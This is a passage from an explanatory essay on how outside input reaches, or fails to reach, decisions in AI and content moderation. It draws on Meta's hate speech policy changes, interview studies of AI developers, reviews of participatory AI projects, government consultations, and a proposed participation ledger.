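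Five months later the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook was changing how its software detected hate speech. The written rules treated "men are pigs" the same way as a slur against Black people, because both attacked a protected group. Under a project known internally as "worst of the worst", the software would concentrate on the most harmful attacks, including those on Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people, and stop automatically deleting milder remarks about men, white people or Americans. The newspaper reported that Facebook was deleting about 10,000 fewer posts a day as a result.

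This changed how often Facebook made each kind of error, but not its policy. Insults to men still broke the rules, so leaving them up was under-enforcement, but Facebook had decided that this error mattered least. The reported drop does not show whether Black users had fewer harmless posts removed or saw less abuse. The man with the screenshot might have been worse off, because software tuned to catch more anti-gay slurs would also catch the ones that people quoted in protest.

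Internal research gave Facebook a strong reason to act. According to an April 2020 document that the *Post* described in November 2021, roughly 90% of the hate speech Facebook removed expressed contempt or disgust toward white people and men. Yet when researchers asked users which posts were the most hateful, most of their examples targeted minorities. Murphy told the newspaper that Facebook had not shared these measurements with the auditors. The auditors therefore could not have used the company's best evidence to argue for the change. The audit may have helped Facebook's researchers persuade the company, but so may the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the advertisers' boycott in the summer of 2020.

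### The hateful conduct changes of January 2025

Outside pressure could also lead a company to relax its rules. In January 2025, when it raised its thresholds, Meta also renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct" and relaxed it. Among other changes, the new policy allows users to call people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender.

Meta had usually asked employees and outside experts to comment on such changes over several months. This time, the *New York Times* reported, Zuckerberg worked with a small group for about six weeks, and the changes surprised some of the company's policy staff. The Oversight Board said in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not disclosed what human rights assessment, if any, it had carried out beforehand. Meta appears not to have consulted organisations that represent gay and transgender people. Those groups had helped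 shape the earlier rules for years, but Meta was not obliged to consult them before changing the rules.

Measuring the consequences would require counting the hate speech aimed at each group. BSR recommended such a count in 2022, partly because Meta could not say whether antisemitic posts had increased during the fighting of May 2021. Meta explored the idea for three years, then dropped it in December 2025, citing limited resources and saying that "overall changes and updates" to its policies took precedence. As a result, Meta has published no figures showing whether attacks on gay and transgender people became more common after it relaxed the rule.

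## Interviews and reviews on why input does or does not reach decisions

Meta cited limited resources when it abandoned its plan to count hate speech by target group. Companies rarely explain such choices further, but their employees sometimes do. Researchers have interviewed people who build AI systems about what happens to outside input. They have also reviewed published projects to see when outsiders joined and what they could change.

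### What people inside AI companies report

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviews took place around the release of ChatGPT, before Anthropic and OpenAI ran their large public input exercises, so they are best read as a record of that period.

The interviewees thought well of participation. Some saw it as a moral obligation, and one said it should also be good business, because a company that understands what people need can sell them better products. But few had much experience with it. When asked which methods they had used, they tended to list methods they had heard of instead. The method they mentioned most was asking people outside the company, usually experts, for feedback on a product.

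Interviewees named several obstacles. Involving the public takes time and money, and few staff had the training for it. Often nobody was clearly responsible, so one team might not know that another had already done similar work. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, and doing so might reveal commercial secrets or attract bad publicity. Consulting people about general-purpose models was especially hard because these models have no settled use. One interviewee recalled a public discussion of the benefits and harms of AI models that was so general that the company saw no useful result.

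A company that paid for participation might still not want to hear the result. One interviewee, whose project had enough money, was told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described colleagues who treated a conversation with "some Black people" as proof that a system was fair.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations and mostly reached people who were already interested in the subject. These people should know of more participation than their colleagues do, so their lack of experience with it suggests that it was rare, although one employee cannot know everything a large company does.

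For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI in various industries and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 58% had involved typical users of their system. Although 28% said the system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said it affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved them. Respondents were not significantly more likely to involve groups they expected the system to affect, but this test was weak because only about five respondents had involved the public.

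Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late, once the team had something to show. None described choosing a system's purpose together with its users or the people it would affect. Eight also said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with commercial interests, and seven that it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about "bad press". In that case, the input reached an employee who understood it but did not have the power to act on it.

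Legal duties seem to have more effect. Only 28% of the survey's respondents said they involved people to meet legal requirements, but among those who did, it ranked as the second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report how they agreed on a system's purpose with the people it affects. Most of Groves and colleagues' interviewees also wanted some regulation, though one expected companies to look for ways around it.

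Neither study focused on trust and safety teams, who run content moderation and may have different reasons for using or ignoring input. Some obstacles probably apply to them too. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, companies struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Tight deadlines and employment through contractors also keep annotators away from the teams that use their labels. An annotator who notices that the category "hateful" does not suit quoted slurs may therefore have no way to tell those teams.

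### When outsiders join and what they can change

Two reviews give very different impressions of when outsiders become involved. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, selected 80 papers from computing conference proceedings that described designing an AI system with participatory methods, leaving out papers that only called for participation or criticised it. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, built a public atlas of 131 projects, starting from an existing collection of 95. To qualify, a project needed a publicly documented way for outsiders to influence decisions, so user testing alone did not count.

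| What outsiders had a part in | 80 published papers | 131 projects in the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the project | 10% | 65% |
| The model itself | 10% | 12% (training), 7% (development) |
| User interface or design | 100% | 18% |
| Evaluation | Not counted | 44% |
| Governance | Not counted | 55% |

The gap in the first row does not mean participation moved to an earlier stage between 2023 and 2026. The atlas included only projects that gave outsiders some influence, and it focused on public, civic and humanitarian work, where organisers may be more willing to share decisions. Half of its projects were in North America or Europe, partly because the searches used mostly English and German sources. Mushkani warns that the atlas cannot show how common any form of participation is.

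The figures for the model itself are more informative because they agree. The atlas's rule should have favoured projects in which outsiders had a say over the model, yet it contains few of them. Delgado and colleagues' category includes choosing the features, what the model should optimise, and the threshold for a decision. In a moderation system, these choices largely determine whether the man's screenshot of a slur stays up.

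Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 papers. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 did so only once. Community members stayed involved from start to finish in three projects. Participants could not reject the use of AI in any project. This partly reflects how the papers were selected, since a project that dropped AI would not have produced a paper about designing an AI system.

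Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the researchers behind these projects and found that many relied on substitutes for the people affected, such as teachers speaking for children or employees speaking for others in their demographic group. Some projects asked people to rank options and then trained a model to vote on their behalf. In one of these, participants' priorities changed so much during the ranking that a researcher compared modelling them to "trying to hit a moving target". A company that trained a model on a community's views of a slur would have the same problem, and would also need to notice when use of the word changed.

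### How governments lost input

Companies can keep their consultations private, but some governments publish every comment they receive. Aaronson and Moreno chose Australia, Colombia and the United States partly because their governments do this, so input is probably easier to trace in these three cases than in most. None of the three received more than 510 submissions, and input was lost at different points.

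Colombia lost most of the potential public input on its draft AI roadmap before anyone could comment. The ministry released the draft two days before the nine-day consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent reported difficulty finding it. Academics and industry leaders had an earlier chance to influence the text because the ministry had already consulted them.

The American consultation concerned AI models that anyone can download and modify. It reached more ordinary people, and individuals sent 74% of the comments. However, it asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. On 21 March 2024, six days before the deadline, the official in charge said the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. Aaronson and Moreno found that the agency's July report did not show how the comments had influenced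 it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency used them.

Australia did more to collect input and to explain what it did with it. It invited submissions and held a town hall and 11 roundtables, which drew 549 attendances in all. Its response addressed suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance industry body and an anonymous individual, so commenters did not need to represent an organisation to get an answer. The government did not publish who attended the events, so the influence of what was said there is harder to trace than that of the written comments.

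Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments was responsive, but the remedies seem to differ by country. Colombia needed a longer consultation and an easily available draft, while the United States needed to explain what it had done with the comments.

### The participation-washing critique

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation appears to share influence while mainly extracting something from participants. They distinguish participation as work (such as supplying data or labels), as consultation, and as justice, which requires a genuine and long-term relationship. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane and colleagues, describes a precedent from the 1970s and 1980s, when large American companies involved office workers in designing the technology they would use.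 Their involvement improved the products, but it did not necessarily benefit the workers who took part and was very unlikely to give them power.

The critique implies that participation fails to influence decisions because organisations do not pay participants, involve them too late and keep control. The evidence is strongest on timing, since both the interviews and Delgado and colleagues' review suggest that most people join too late to change a system's purpose. But late input can still correct mistakes. If a community group reports that a finished classifier misclassifies a phrase, the company can retrain it, even though the group had no say in whether to build it.

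A company's control over the final decision clearly matters when a manager asks for a different answer or ignores a risk. But this control does not fully explain why input fails to reach decisions, because companies that kept it have sometimes acted on what they heard, as Anthropic did when it added a principle on disability rights. Whether a company uses its control to ignore input depends on its incentives, its budget and how much the change would cost. Several of Groves and colleagues' interviewees worried about tokenism but lacked the time or money to do better, so participation can be superficial even when nobody intends to deceive the participants.

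The link with unpaid work is weaker. Not paying people may be unfair, but paying them does not ensure that anyone listens. Annotators, for example, are usually paid but do not choose the categories they apply. Pay probably matters more for who takes part, since people with little money or free time are less able to volunteer. Contributors' work can also produce something valuable to them. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a project by Nekoto and colleagues that developed translation systems for over 30 African languages, with contributors who had no formal scientific training.

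None of these studies compares similar projects that differ only in pay, timing or control, so the claim that these factors affect whether input reaches decisions is plausible but untested. A company building hate speech classifiers for 20 languages could test the effect of timing by consulting speakers of ten randomly chosen languages before labelling begins and speakers of the other ten after training. It could then compare how many suggestions it adopted from each group, and how many harmless and hateful posts each classifier got wrong, to see whether earlier involvement helped.

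### Whether a little consultation is better than none

Many people who run small consultations know that these have limits. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours with participants, but argued that this was better than nothing. There is a good case for this view, because one person who knows something the experts do not can be enough to find an error, even without a vote or a seat on a board. In Denver, for example, planners changed their minds about consumer education after residents explained why they used expensive local shops.

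Whether a panel finds a problem depends heavily on who attends. Suppose a company's experts forgot to include quoted slurs in their test posts, and each gay participant has an independent 30% chance of noticing, while nobody else would notice. A panel of 20 with two gay members has a 51% chance of finding the problem (1 − 0.7²). With ten gay members, the chance rises to 97%. A short meeting with people likely to notice the problem may therefore reveal more than a long one with a representative sample.

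A small consultation can do harm. By the same calculation, with two gay members there is a 49% chance that nobody mentions the problem, and the company may take their silence as approval. Delgado and colleagues likewise reject the idea that some participation is always better than none, because it can exploit participants, strengthen those who already dominate a community, or replace more serious participation.

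There is little direct evidence that consultation finds errors experts miss. Kallina and colleagues rate current industry practice as making a medium contribution to anticipating risks, but only for the groups that companies already involve, and a very low contribution to sharing power. They based these ratings on their own judgement and did not count the risks that outsiders found. In a better test, experts would list a system's problems before a consultation, and researchers would then count the real problems that only participants had noticed. Even if participants did find problems that experts had missed, it would still be difficult to get management to act on them.

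### What interviews and documents miss

A dozen interviews can explain why a team ignored a finding, but they are too few to show how often this happens. Employees may blame management for decisions they helped to make, and they may be unable to speak freely. Three of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed refused to be quoted.

Public documents also don't always show whether input had any effect. A company might correct its guidance after a phone call from a civil society group and never mention it, or publish a long account of a consultation that changed nothing. Reviews of documents mostly count opportunities to influence a project, not how much participants changed it. Someone who helps define a project's purpose may have less effect than someone who finds a serious fault in the finished product.

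These studies also did not measure whether participation reduced a system's errors or their unequal distribution, or whether the people affected accepted its decisions. They help explain how input fails to reach decisions, but they cannot show that moderation would improve if more input reached them.

### A ledger that links input to changes

Mushkani proposes a participation ledger that would link each contribution to a change and a repeatable test, and would also record the terms on which people took part. For example, if a gay rights group supplied the posts for a test on quoted slurs, the entry would include what the group was paid and how the company may use the posts, perhaps for testing but not for training.

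The proposal also includes "capability vouchers". If a later version of the classifier failed the test, an authorised community representative could use a voucher to ask the company to pause it until it passed. Vouchers would work only if the company had agreed to honour them. "Participation credits" would record when a contribution proved useful again, so that the company could pay for its continuing value.

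Mushkani checked what such records currently lack by examining the public documents of four urban planning projects that used AI. Three described how they had recruited participants, but only one gave the terms of payment. None fully documented the links between particular contributions and changes to the system. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether participants were unpaid or ignored, though the gaps do not prove that they were.

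The ledger is almost untested. In February 2026 Mushkani reported that sample entries fitted the proposed data format, but did not report anyone using it with a working system. A trial would need to test whether an independent reviewer could trace a contribution to a change within a reasonable time, and whether companies would pause a feature. It would also have to protect participants, because a detailed record of who objected to what could expose them to retaliation.

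Even a complete ledger would record only what developers say they changed and why. Its design would make later changes to an entry detectable. A company would also need to enter its existing plans before asking for comments, so that participants aren't credited with changes it had already planned.
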